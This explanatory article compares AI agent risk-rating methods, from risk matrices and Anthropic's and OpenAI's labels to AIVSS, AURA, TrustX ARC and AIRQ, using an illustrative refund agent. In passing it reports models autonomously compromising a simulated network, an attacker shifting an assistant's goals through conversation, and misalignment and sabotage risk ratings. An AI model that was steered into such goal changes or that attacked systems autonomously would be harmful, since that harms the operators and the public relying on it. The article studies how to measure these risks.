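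A team that wants a lower rating can also split a risk in two. Suppose the 51% chance of losing $11,000 has two independent causes, each with a 30% chance of producing that loss. The team gets one high rating if it enters them as a single risk, but two medium ratings if it enters them separately.

### Are matrices still worth using?

Matrices remain very common. Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen reported in 2016 that 61% of cybersecurity professionals used some form of one. Defenders usually say that a matrix makes risks visible, gives a group something to discuss, and works when nobody can estimate probability or severity very precisely. The examples above also assume known figures, and someone who knew that the chance was 11% and the loss $11,000 would not need a matrix. The realistic alternative is often unaided judgement, and Cox's proofs don't show that this is any better. Cox advised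 people to use matrices with caution and to explain the judgements behind them.

This defence seems strongest for a first sort that separates trivial risks from alarming ones. It is weaker for ratings that other people will compare. A rater who can place a risk between 10% and 50% has already made a rough estimate and could write down "about 15%". There is also some evidence against the poets' worry about false precision. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them into coarser categories like those that intelligence agencies use. The rounding made the forecasts less accurate, so the finer numbers had contained information.

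Few controlled trials have tested how people use risk matrices. Holly Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments with a total of 2,699 people and reported in 2022 that a matrix did not always help people more than plain text. People understood a matrix better when its axis labels increased in the same uneven steps as the quantities they represented. Proto and colleagues later ran two experiments and found preliminary evidence that colour distorts decisions, because people put extra value on moving a risk across a colour boundary. The effect was stronger, or appeared only, among people who were good with numbers.

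That could be expensive. If the company cuts the 51% chance of losing $11,000 to 49%, the label improves from high to medium and the company saves an average of $220 a year. If it cuts the 9% chance of losing $900,000 to 1%, it saves an average of $72,000 a year, but the label stays at medium.

One fix is to define the labels by expected loss and print the range beside the word, as Budescu's results suggest. With boundaries at $10,000 and $100,000 a year, the risks of $1,210 and $5,610 are both low and the risk of $81,000 is medium, which at least puts them in the right order. The refund agent's everyday errors and the shared trick together cost an average of $59,200 a year, so its label would read "medium ($10,000 to $100,000 a year)". The average doesn't show that the company loses $400,000 in one year out of ten, so the label should probably give that figure as well.

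### Anthropic's "low"

AI developers have the same problem when they rate much larger harms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports on the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, roughly meaning model behavior that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. In 2025 the company rated a related risk, sabotage by its models, as "very low but not negligible". According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, this meant that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to later catastrophes, but "significant" is also undefined.

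Anthropic used the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In August it raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

The August rating covers named models as of 15 July 2026 and rates the expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary by Mowshowitz. Anthropic also defines "known", "severe" and "pervasive" misalignment ("pervasive" means present across a wide range of inputs). But none of the definitions that Mowshowitz discusses gives "low" a number or shows where "very low" ends.

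The argument for the label also consists largely of words for probability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely", and that any catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". To estimate the risk, a reader has to put numbers on both phrases and combine them with the size of the harm. One reader might take "very unlikely" as 10% and assume that safeguards prevent 60% of the harm, so the expected harm is 10% × 40% = 4% of the full harm. Another might use 1% and 80%, which gives 0.2%. These estimates differ by a factor of 20, even though both readers accept the argument.

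The move from "very low" to "low" is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the incidents. The August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, concludes that its claims support "very low" for the pathways to harm it analysed, but settles on "low" out of caution. Mowshowitz points out that the total could not have been below "low", because Anthropic rates one part of it, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". Raising a rating because of uncertainty is reasonable when the rating describes an expected harm. Suppose a company believes the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, then comes to think there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. Its overall estimate rises to about 1 in 900, or 11 times as high, even though its best guess hasn't changed. But readers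 can't tell from the label whether Anthropic's estimate rose by a factor of two or a hundred.

METR published its view of the August rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with "low" as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. (Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions.)

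The reasons for a rating matter because they determine how long it stays accurate. If the risk is low because the models are not capable enough to do great harm, the rating could be out of date with the next model. If it is low because the safeguards work, the rating might stay accurate for longer. Agreement on the word is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kent's colleagues had all approved the phrase "serious possibility", but the odds they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

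A written threshold makes disagreement easier to see. Anthropic also rates the risk that AI will dangerously speed up AI research, and has an early warning threshold for it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating of this risk as "very low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published in November, after METR had been given much fuller access to the company's data. It accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Without the threshold, the two organisations would have appeared to agree.

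*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was giving a personal view, would rather see companies and outside investigators publish far more of the underlying evidence than see auditors check the present claims. That seems right for catastrophic risks, where any number would be partly a guess. Still, if a company said a risk was "low, by which we mean less than 1 in 1,000 a year", METR could dispute that guess.

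### OpenAI's "Critical"

OpenAI ties its labels to written descriptions of what a model can do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, with the right tools but without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

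An outsider can test much of this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than an earlier test network and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. AISI concluded in December that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

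The test supports the rating but doesn't prove it. The result is good evidence that the models can carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target. But Zero Energy is a single simulated network, not many real ones. No staff were defending it at the time, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. OpenAI's threshold is also somewhat open to interpretation, since "many" and "well-defended" have no fixed meaning. Even so, AISI could design a test directly relevant to the rating, whereas it is hard to think of an equivalent test for "low".

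One weakness of written thresholds is that the company that writes them can change them. Anthropic's August report includes revised thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. A threshold is more useful for comparison if someone other than the rated company controls its wording.

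The labels "Critical" and "low" also measure different things. OpenAI's "Critical" describes what a model can do, and AISI ran its test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's "low" describes how much harm to expect with the safeguards on. The same model could receive both labels, so comparing them would tell a buyer very little about which company's model was safer.

The refund agent's owner could borrow OpenAI's approach and rate the agent high if, in 1,000 scripted conversations with dishonest customers, it ever pays more than $200 on one order without approval. Another company could run the same test on its own agent, and the two ratings would mean the same thing. The test would show whether the limit holds, but an insurer would still have to find out how many dishonest customers each company has.

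## Combining factors into a score

Two raters can agree on every fact about an agent, and on what "high" means, and still give it different labels because they combine the facts differently. The simplest rules add up points, as Palo Alto Networks' product does, or take a weighted average, as the FSI template does. Four methods published for AI agents each use a different rule. AIVSS adds an agent's traits to the severity of a software flaw, AURA takes a weighted average, TrustX ARC uses the worst factor, and AIRQ rewards capability that comes with enough protection.

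The inputs for the refund agent below are illustrative. They follow each method's printed criteria as closely as possible, but another rater could reasonably choose differently.

### AIVSS: a flaw made worse by the agent around it

AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent can turn an ordinary flaw into a serious one. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database. The flaw is already dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw could read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

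Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). It updated the formula, so a score means little without the version number. The rater starts with the flaw's score under version 4.0 of CVSS, then scores ten traits of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up to get a factor sum. The final score is

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor.

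The term 10 − CVSS is the gap between the flaw's own score and the maximum, and the factor sum determines how much of that gap the agent's traits fill. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to, and 0.50 if neither is known to have happened. OWASP's default is 0.97, partly because attacks on agents often consist of plain sentences that anyone can copy. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. As in CVSS, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

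Suppose the refund agent's payment tool fails to check whose order it is refunding, and this flaw has a CVSS score of 5.0. The ten traits might score as follows.

| Trait | The refund agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Pays refunds in the live system without approval | 1 |
| Tools | Can read and write, within tight limits | 0.5 |
| Natural language | Customers' messages lead directly to payments | 1 |
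| Context | Uses a narrow range of information, mainly the order | 0.5 |
| Unpredictability | Responses vary, within strict limits | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Logs every step, but the model's reasoning is hard to trace | 0.5 |
| Memory | Lasts for one session | 0.5 |
| Changes of identity | None; always uses the same account | 0 |
| Work with other agents | None | 0 |
| Self-modification | None | 0 |
| Factor sum | | 4.5 |

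With the default multiplier and no mitigation, the score is 5.0 + 5.0 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 7.18, which rounds to 7.2 and is rated high. With strong mitigation, the score is 7.18 × 0.67 = 4.8, which is rated medium. Other small changes can move the score out of the high band.

| Change to the inputs | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | High |
| Opacity scores 0, because the agent logs every step | 6.9 | Medium |
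| Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw or shown how to | 6.1 | Medium |
| Partial mitigation | 6.0 | Medium |
| Strong mitigation | 4.8 | Medium |

The right mitigation factor for the $200 limit is unclear. The company has tested the limit and the payment system enforces it, which supports treating it as strong mitigation. However, it only restricts what a thief can take from each order, and a thief can place many orders. The limit has also already lowered the score, since it is part of the reason the tools score 0.5 and not 1.

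The choice matters because the mitigation factor applies to the whole score. The part in square brackets can't exceed 10, so strong mitigation caps every score at 6.7, and no flaw can be rated high, however bad it is. In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker takes over an agent that can run code on a company's internal systems. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9, but the AIVSS score would drop to 6.6, or medium, if the rater accepted the safeguards as strong. OWASP makes strong mitigation hard to claim, because raters have to assume that safeguards are weak unless someone demonstrates otherwise. It calls the 0.67 floor provisional. The designers agreed on it by consensus and plan to adjust it once organisations report how well their safeguards work.

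Without mitigation, the scores bunch together at the high end, because a flaw with a lower CVSS score has more room below 10 and gets a larger increase. For an agent with a factor sum of 8, the formula with the default multiplier reduces to about 7.8 + 0.22 × CVSS. Every flaw in that agent is rated at least high, and any flaw with a CVSS score of 5.4 or more is rated critical. For the refund agent, the formula is about 4.4 + 0.56 × CVSS, so none of its unmitigated flaws can be rated low, even those with CVSS scores near zero.

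OWASP's ten worked examples show the same bunching. Their CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, including one rated low and three rated medium, but their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated critical and three high. These are examples of severe risks, with factor sums of 6.5 or more and no mitigation, but the severity labels would give a security team with similar agents little help in deciding what to fix first.

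The lowest of the ten scores is also open to question. It is for a case in which an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goals through conversation until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw's CVSS score of 2.1 and factor sum of 6.5 give 7.1, or high. The sum includes a full point for self-modification, on the grounds that the agent updates its own goals, but OWASP's rubric reserves a full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and run code. A stricter rater might give half a point, which would lower the score to 6.7, or medium.

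OWASP describes the scores as ordinal and tells users not to average them across flaws. It says that 9.4 and 9.7 should count as equivalent because both are critical, but that the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 is meaningful because it crosses a boundary between bands. This advice is somewhat inconsistent. If a gap of 0.3 means nothing within a band, a gap of 0.4 can't mean much just because it crosses a boundary. The boundary is probably better seen as a practical rule for deciding what gets attention.

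A single score also doesn't show what needs fixing. A flaw with a CVSS score of 7.1 in software with none of the ten traits would get an AIVSS score of 7.1, the same as the manipulated assistant. The obvious remedy for the ordinary software is to fix the flaw, while for the assistant OWASP recommends restrictions such as shortening its memory or adding human oversight. A reader can tell the two cases apart only from the inputs, and OWASP makes recording them optional.

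Finally, the 7.2 score is for one flaw, not for the refund agent as a whole. OWASP suggests that a committee label each agent high, moderate or low, based on its AIVSS scores and "qualitative judgment". There is no formula for this step, so two committees with identical scores could choose different labels.

### AURA: a weighted average

In AURA, the method by Satta Chiris and Mishra for rating single actions, a language model, with human review where needed, gives the action a score from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as consent, privacy and reversibility. Each dimension has a weight, and the result is

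γ = 100 × Σ(u × s) / Σu,

where s is the score on a dimension and u is that dimension's weight. If a dimension matters in several contexts, such as an untrusted website and an unverified user, s is itself a weighted average over those contexts. The sample band for medium runs from 30 to 60.

For example, a $200 refund to an account opened that morning might score 0.9 for autonomy because nobody approves it, and 0.6 for reversibility because the money would be hard to recover. It would score 0.1 for privacy because it reveals little personal data, and 0.1 for knock-on effects because it affects no other system. The refund's overall risk label depends on how much weight each factor gets.

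| Dimension | Score | Equal weights | More weight on autonomy | More weight on privacy and knock-on effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Reversibility | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Knock-on effects | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Result | | 42.5 (medium) | 68 (high) | 26 (low) |

A retailer that loses a lot of money to fraud could sensibly choose the weights that give 68, and a company recovering from a data breach could sensibly choose the ones that give 26. With the sample bands, the first company would send the refund to a person for review and the second would pay it automatically, even though they agree on every factor's score. Someone who is free to choose the weights can get any result between 10 and 90, the lowest and highest scores in the table.

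The choice of dimensions has a similar effect. Suppose the company starts with equal weights and adds two dimensions that have nothing to do with refunds, such as physical safety and environmental damage. The refund scores 0 on both, so the total is still 1.7, but the company now divides it by six instead of four. The result falls from 42.5 to 28, and the rating drops from medium to low, although the refund is as risky as before.

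Satta Chiris and Mishra seem too optimistic when they say that putting the result on a scale from 0 to 100 makes it comparable across tasks and systems, so that thresholds can transfer between them. The common scale guarantees only that results have the same possible minimum and maximum. Users can edit the dimensions, weights and thresholds, and a language model can generate new dimensions while the agent is running. One suggested weighting gives 50% to core dimensions that apply everywhere, 40% to dimensions for the industry and 10% to those for the particular action. That would help, but two companies that gave the same core scores could still be as much as 50 points apart overall.

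AURA has a safeguard against averages that hide a serious problem. It measures how unevenly the risk is spread as well as the average, using a concentration coefficient equal to 200 times the weighted standard deviation of the scores. Zero means every dimension has the same score, and 100 is the maximum. The refund's coefficient is 68 with equal weights and 58 with the weights that give it a low average, so a careful reader would notice that something is wrong. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review when the average is low but the spread is high. However, they set no threshold for a high spread, and under their sample bands every low-scoring action is approved automatically. A company would have to decide whether the review or the automatic approval takes priority.

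In the paper's own example, an agent that signs up for websites tries to submit a user's personal data to an untrusted site. The action scores 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility. Its overall score is 58, so the agent must confirm the user's email address and identity before it continues. A simple average of those three dimensions would be 69, which is rated high and would send the decision to a person.

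### TrustX ARC: the worst factor decides

Liu and colleagues designed TrustX ARC to prevent this kind of dilution. The rater scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and assigns it one of five autonomy levels. The agent is high risk if any dimension scores 3 or if it has the top autonomy level. It is medium risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and low risk otherwise.

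The refund agent could score 3 for action authority, because it can execute payments, and 3 for blast radius, because it deals with the public. It might score 2 for autonomy, system reach, memory, reversibility, data sensitivity and the ways data can leave the system. It scores 1 for the remaining four dimensions, such as control over other agents. The total is 22 and the average is 1.83, but a single 3 is enough to rate the agent as high risk.

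Liu and colleagues write that the average helps to separate medium from low. In fact, it never decides the tier:

- If any dimension scores 3, the agent is high whatever the average.
- If the highest score is 2, the agent is medium whatever the average.
- If every dimension scores 1, the average is exactly 1, so the condition that it must be below 1.5 adds nothing.

An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one dimension to score 2 or higher, and that score already makes the agent medium or high. Removing the average from the method would therefore leave every label unchanged. The average could still help rank agents within a tier, but Liu and colleagues don't use it that way.

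The rule also makes a low rating very hard to get. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each give 531,441 combinations. Only one is rated low, while 4,095 are rated medium and 527,345, about 99%, are rated high. Real agents aren't spread evenly over the combinations, so the share of agents rated high may not be 99%. But to be rated low, an agent must have no memory and handle only non-sensitive data, and a person must approve everything it does. Of the seven sample profiles that Liu and colleagues provide, four are rated high and three medium. One of those rated medium is a tool that only suggests code for a programmer to accept.

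Liu and colleagues discuss the objection that this is too restrictive. They mention ambient voice technology, which the UK's National Health Service began using despite its high-risk features and which they credit with large gains in clinical efficiency. They answer that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to add safeguards. The principle is sensible, because a refund agent that could empty the company's bank account wouldn't be any safer without memory.

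Safeguards may not change the label. If the company cut the refund limit from $200 to $20, the agent would still be rated high because it would still deal with the public. A company that can review only ten of its 40 agents might find that 30 are rated high, and the method wouldn't help it choose among them.

When the worst factor sets the rating, the result can also depend heavily on how the rater reads a few cells of the rubric. For blast radius, a score of 1 means that harm would reach a single user or a small group, and a score of 3 covers anything "public-facing". A wrongful refund usually affects one customer, but the agent serves the public, so both descriptions fit. The sample profiles give knowledge assistants a 1, even though one of the examples is an agent that answers customers' questions. If the rater followed that precedent and also decided that a $200 limit falls short of "full"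 authority to execute transactions, the refund agent would be rated medium.

### AIRQ: capability matched by defence

Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) ranks more than 100 agents, using a formula that seems very strange until one knows what it measures. It has three inputs. Attack surface (A) runs from 1 to 10 and measures how easily an attacker can compromise the agent. Blast radius (B) also runs from 1 to 10 and measures how much damage a compromised agent could do. Defence (D) runs from 0 to 15 and measures the agent's protections. The score is

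AIRQ = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5).

When D is 7, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the score is B. A larger attack surface lowers the score when D is below 7 and raises it when D is above 7.

AIRQ is meant for products in their default settings, so applying it to one company's refund agent goes somewhat beyond its intended use. Blast radius is a weighted average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 4. The refund agent can't run code, deploy software or see any passwords, so it scores 0 on three of them. It might score 1 for network access (weight 20%), 1 for read-only access to records (15%) and 2 for acting on its own with an approval gate (15%). The weighted sum is 0.65 out of a possible 4, which gives a blast radius of about 1.6 out of 10.

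Any agent that reads material from outsiders, has access to private data and can send information out scores at least 4.8 for attack surface. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". If the agent's defence score is 7, which Adversa AI regards as adequate, its AIRQ score is 1.6. Scores below 3 indicate critical risk.

"Critical risk" is an odd label for an agent with adequate defences that can't do much damage. Adversa AI's separate scales for the three inputs rate the refund agent's attack surface as medium risk and its blast radius and defence as low risk. Adversa AI also sorts agents into four groups by attack surface and defence. Despite its critical-risk label, the refund agent belongs with the "Tight Operators", which Adversa AI describes as "Safe but not maximizing utility".

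Better defences wouldn't change the refund agent's critical label. Even with the maximum defence score of 15, it would get only about 2.5. Any agent with a blast radius below 1.7 is critical at every possible level of attack surface and defence. Giving the refund agent more power would improve its label. If the company let it run any command on its computer, its blast radius would rise to 3.1. With the defence score still at 7, its AIRQ score would also rise to 3.1, and its label would change from critical to high. An agent with the same defence score and a blast radius of 8 would be in the best band, minimal risk.

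This is because, according to Adversa AI, the AIRQ score shows how much "AI Risk Appetite" an agent supports, meaning how much capability an organisation can adopt when the defences match the exposure. The score doesn't measure expected harm, and it deliberately penalises limited capability, even when the defences are good. A buyer choosing between two powerful coding agents could reasonably want such a score, because learning that a weak agent is safer wouldn't help them much. But the band names are a problem, because a weak agent gets a low score and is then labelled a critical risk. Adversa AI calls the bands a recommended reading aid and advises users to look at the evidence behind them, but someone who sees only the label will probably think the agent is dangerous.

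The weights also suit some agents better than others. Adversa AI says they reflect an editorial judgement about which factors matter most. Running code, using the network, reaching files, obtaining credentials and deploying software make up 85% of the blast radius. The remaining 15% is for autonomous action, which includes payments. If the refund agent could pay out $10 million at a time with nobody able to stop it, and nothing else changed, its blast radius would be 2.4, which is still in the low-risk band.

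### Arithmetic with scores that only show order

AIVSS, AURA and AIRQ all add or multiply scores that people assigned by judgement. Liu and colleagues also average such scores, though they don't need the average. Most of these scores are ordinal, so the results depend partly on the numbers the designers happened to choose.

Suppose one agent scores medium on two factors, and another scores low on one and high on the other. If low, medium and high are worth 1, 2 and 3, the two agents tie with an average of 2. If they are worth 1, 2 and 5, the second agent is rated riskier, with an average of 3 against 2. If they are worth 1, 4 and 5, the first is rated riskier, with an average of 4 against 3. All three sets of numbers put low, medium and high in the right order, so the scale gives no reason to prefer one of them.

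Five of the refund agent's ten AIVSS traits are only partly present, and each counts as 0.5 in its score. Nobody has shown that a partly present trait adds exactly half as much risk as a fully present one. If OWASP had chosen 0.3, the factor sum would be 3.5 and the score would be 6.7, which would change the label from high to medium. OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores because they are ordinal, but its formula for each score adds up ten ordinal trait values.

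The worst-factor rule in TrustX ARC doesn't have this problem. It depends only on which score is highest, so the result is the same whichever numbers stand for low, medium and high. But it ignores all the other scores. An agent with one 3 gets the same label as an agent with twelve 3s, which is a serious drawback for anyone who needs to rank them.

Multiplying and capping scores can fix particular faults but may create others. *Recursive Governance* shows how a simple sum lets the number of tools swamp everything else. Its plain version multiplies impact (1 to 10) by autonomy (1 to 5) and adds points for each tool. An agent that does nothing but search documents has an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 read-only tools worth half a point each. Its total is 2 + 30 = 32, which would wrongly rank it near the top risk tier. The paper's solution is to cap the tool points at 20 and take a weighted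 sum:

R = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool points.

The search agent's score falls to 9.2 out of a maximum of 38, which puts it in the lowest of three tiers. The paper also proves that tools alone can't lift an agent out of that tier. This removes one way of distorting the score. But a tool whose effects can't be undone, such as one that sends wire transfers, is worth 5 points, so an agent with four of them also reaches the cap of 20 and gets the same tool score as the search agent. Only the ratings for impact and autonomy separate the two. The paper calls the cap a design choice for its simulation, one that a real company would have to calibrate with its own data.

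Arithmetic on ordinal scores can still be useful, despite the theoretical objections, if it helps predict losses. If a company found that agents with higher totals lost more money, designers could choose the weights that best predicted those losses. But the publications behind these methods don't compare scores with later losses, so for now the weights mostly reflect what their designers think is important.

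OWASP is developing a second method, to use alongside AIVSS, that uses decision trees instead of arithmetic. For the refund agent, assessors might first ask whether it can move money, then whether a tested limit applies, then whether anyone would notice a hundred wrongful payments in a day. Each path would end in an action, such as adding a safeguard before launch. A tree still contains value judgements, but people can see and dispute them more easily than in a weighted sum, where a company can change the outcome by raising a weight from 1 to 3 and few readers would notice.

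### The refund agent under all four methods

Together, the four methods give the refund agent every label from low to critical. The labels differ partly because the methods rate different things. AIVSS scores a flaw, AURA an action, TrustX ARC a system and AIRQ a product. But AIVSS also gives more than one label to the same flaw, and AURA gives more than one to the same action.

None of the methods requires the rater to enter the number of cases or the size of the possible loss. If the company raised the refund limit from $200 to $20,000 and the agent handled ten times as many cases, the TrustX ARC label would stay the same, and the AIVSS and AIRQ scores probably would too. The AURA score would change only if the reviewer chose to raise one of the action's scores.

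| Method and setting | Result | Label | What explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS, no mitigation | 7.2 | High | The agent's traits add 2.2 points to a flaw that CVSS rates as medium |
| AIVSS, strong mitigation | 4.8 | Medium | Accepting the safeguards as strong cuts the whole score by a third |
| AURA, equal weights | 42.5 | Medium | Two low scores offset the high score for autonomy |
| AURA, more weight on autonomy | 68 | High | The highest score gets 60% of the weight |
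| AURA, more weight on privacy and knock-on effects | 26 | Low | The two lowest scores get 75% of the weight |
| TrustX ARC | Highest score 3 | High | One dimension at 3 is enough, and the average of 1.83 has no effect |
| AIRQ, defence of 7 | 1.6 | Critical | The score rewards capability, and the agent has little |

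## Testing whether different raters agree

One rater chose the inputs for the refund agent's scores under all four methods, and another could reasonably have chosen differently. Even if every company used the same method, their ratings would be comparable only when different raters usually reached the same answer, which researchers call inter-rater agreement. The evidence on agreement for AI agents consists of one test of AIVSS and a few studies of related ratings, while agreement on CVSS scores has been studied for longer.

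### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. Agreement within one level also counts "medium" against "high" as a match. This measure is nearly useless on a three-level scale, because only "low" against "high" counts as disagreement.

Both measures can look good by accident. Suppose two reviewers each sort 100 agents into "high" and "not high", with these results:

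| | Second reviewer says high | Second reviewer says not high |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer says high | 0 | 5 |
| First reviewer says not high | 5 | 90 |

The two reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 agents. But the company most needs to know which agents are high risk, and the reviewers never agree on one. Each reviewer calls 95% of the agents "not high". Two people picking labels at random in those proportions would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time.

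Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two reviewers, it is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05. If each had rated half the agents high and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8.

Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works for any number of raters. It is also −0.05 here. A common rule of thumb is not to draw conclusions from ratings with an alpha below 0.67. Gwet's AC2 estimates chance agreement differently, so an uneven spread of labels doesn't lower it. It is 0.89 for the same 100 agents.

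The reviewers appear to have agreed well by AC2 but no better than chance by kappa. One argument for AC2 is that kappa and similar measures can understate agreement when the rated items really are much alike. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts' quality scores differed by only 0.67 points on average, but one such measure was −0.15. Publishing the full table of labels is safest, because readers can then see the ratings used to calculate any of these numbers.

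Raters may agree only because a scale gives most agents the same rating. TrustX ARC rates about 99% of its possible score combinations high, so two raters using it might agree on nearly every agent without reading the files.

Scales with more than two levels also require choosing how much credit to give ratings that are close but not identical. On a four-level scale, ratings one level apart get two-thirds of full credit under linear weighting and eight-ninths under quadratic weighting.

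### The AIVSS test

Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets AI shopping agents buy things on a user's behalf. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) listed 48 threats to systems that use the protocol, and one rater scored them with AIVSS. To test whether others would reach the same results, the researchers recruited eight independent raters, four from universities and four from industry.

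Each rater practised on two examples that didn't count and then worked alone. All eight rated the same five threats. Four also rated one batch of ten, and the other four rated a different ten, which made 120 ratings of 25 threats. For each threat, they filled in 11 CVSS metrics and AIVSS's ten agent traits. The raters never saw a score or chose a label. The researchers calculated both afterwards, so any disagreement came from the inputs, not the arithmetic.

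| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement between pairs of raters | 0.923 | 0.846 to 0.980 |
| AC2, quadratic weights | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
| Alpha, quadratic weights | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |
| Ratings that matched the first rater's band | 111 of 120 | |

These results are good, and much better than the arguments over the refund agent would suggest, possibly because most of the threats belonged in the same band. Aviv and colleagues chose threats from each band in use, including some near the boundary for "high", but they don't report how many fell in each. Only eight of the 48 threats in the full list reach "high" under any of the system designs they considered.

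If the raters used only two neighbouring bands, the published exact agreement of 0.923 and alpha of 0.802 imply that roughly 74% of the ratings are in one band. People guessing in those proportions would agree about 61% of the time. A narrow spread therefore probably explains why AC2 is so close to 1, but it doesn't explain the whole result, because the actual agreement of 92% is far above 61%.

The width of the bands may matter more. The test used version 0.5 of AIVSS, which averages the CVSS score and the factor sum and so pulls most scores towards the middle. Under that version, the refund agent's flaw would score 4.6 and stay medium for any factor sum from 3.5 to 9, so two raters could disagree about most of the ten traits and still give it the same label. In version 0.8, a half-point change on one trait was enough to move the same flaw from high to medium, so the test needs repeating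 with the newer formula.

The raters also had fewer decisions to make than a company would, because Aviv and colleagues fixed the system design for each threat, assumed that someone had shown how to carry out the attack, and gave no credit for safeguards. That credit alone could lower the refund agent's score from 7.2 to 4.8.

Finally, 25 threats is a small sample, so the interval for alpha is wide, running from 0.52 (poor) to 0.98 (nearly perfect). The test does show that people who read the same description and use the same rubric can usually reach the same band, which was far from certain beforehand.

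### When raters have to interpret the evidence

Agreement was lower when two assessors had to look through a project's files. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) scores the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. A second assessor rescored 15 controls in each of two open-source AI projects, using the same list of permitted files. The two assessors gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases (60%) and were within one level in 29.

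Kappa for these 30 pairs is 0.41 with no credit for near misses, 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights, so the choice of weighting can make agreement in the same data look weaker or stronger. In half of the 18 matches, both assessors gave a 0, which is usually the easiest score to agree on because it means they found no evidence of the control.

Most of the disagreement came from documents that described a practice without proving that anyone followed it. In one project, the first assessor scored vulnerability scanning 0 and the second scored it 2. The refund agent's raters would face the same difficulty if a policy required staff to review every refund above $200 but nobody could produce the approval log.

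Huang and colleagues seem too optimistic when they argue that such differences are unlikely to dominate the final results because nearly all of them are only one level. Under the framework's rules, an attack gets the worst possible feasibility rating if any core defence against it scores 0, so a one-level difference can matter a great deal. In seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other gave something higher.

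These results aren't directly comparable with the AIVSS test. They show the two assessors' agreement on individual inputs, whereas the AIVSS figures show agreement on bands calculated from 21 inputs, and many differences between raters disappear in that calculation. The assessors also rated security controls, not the risk of an agent.

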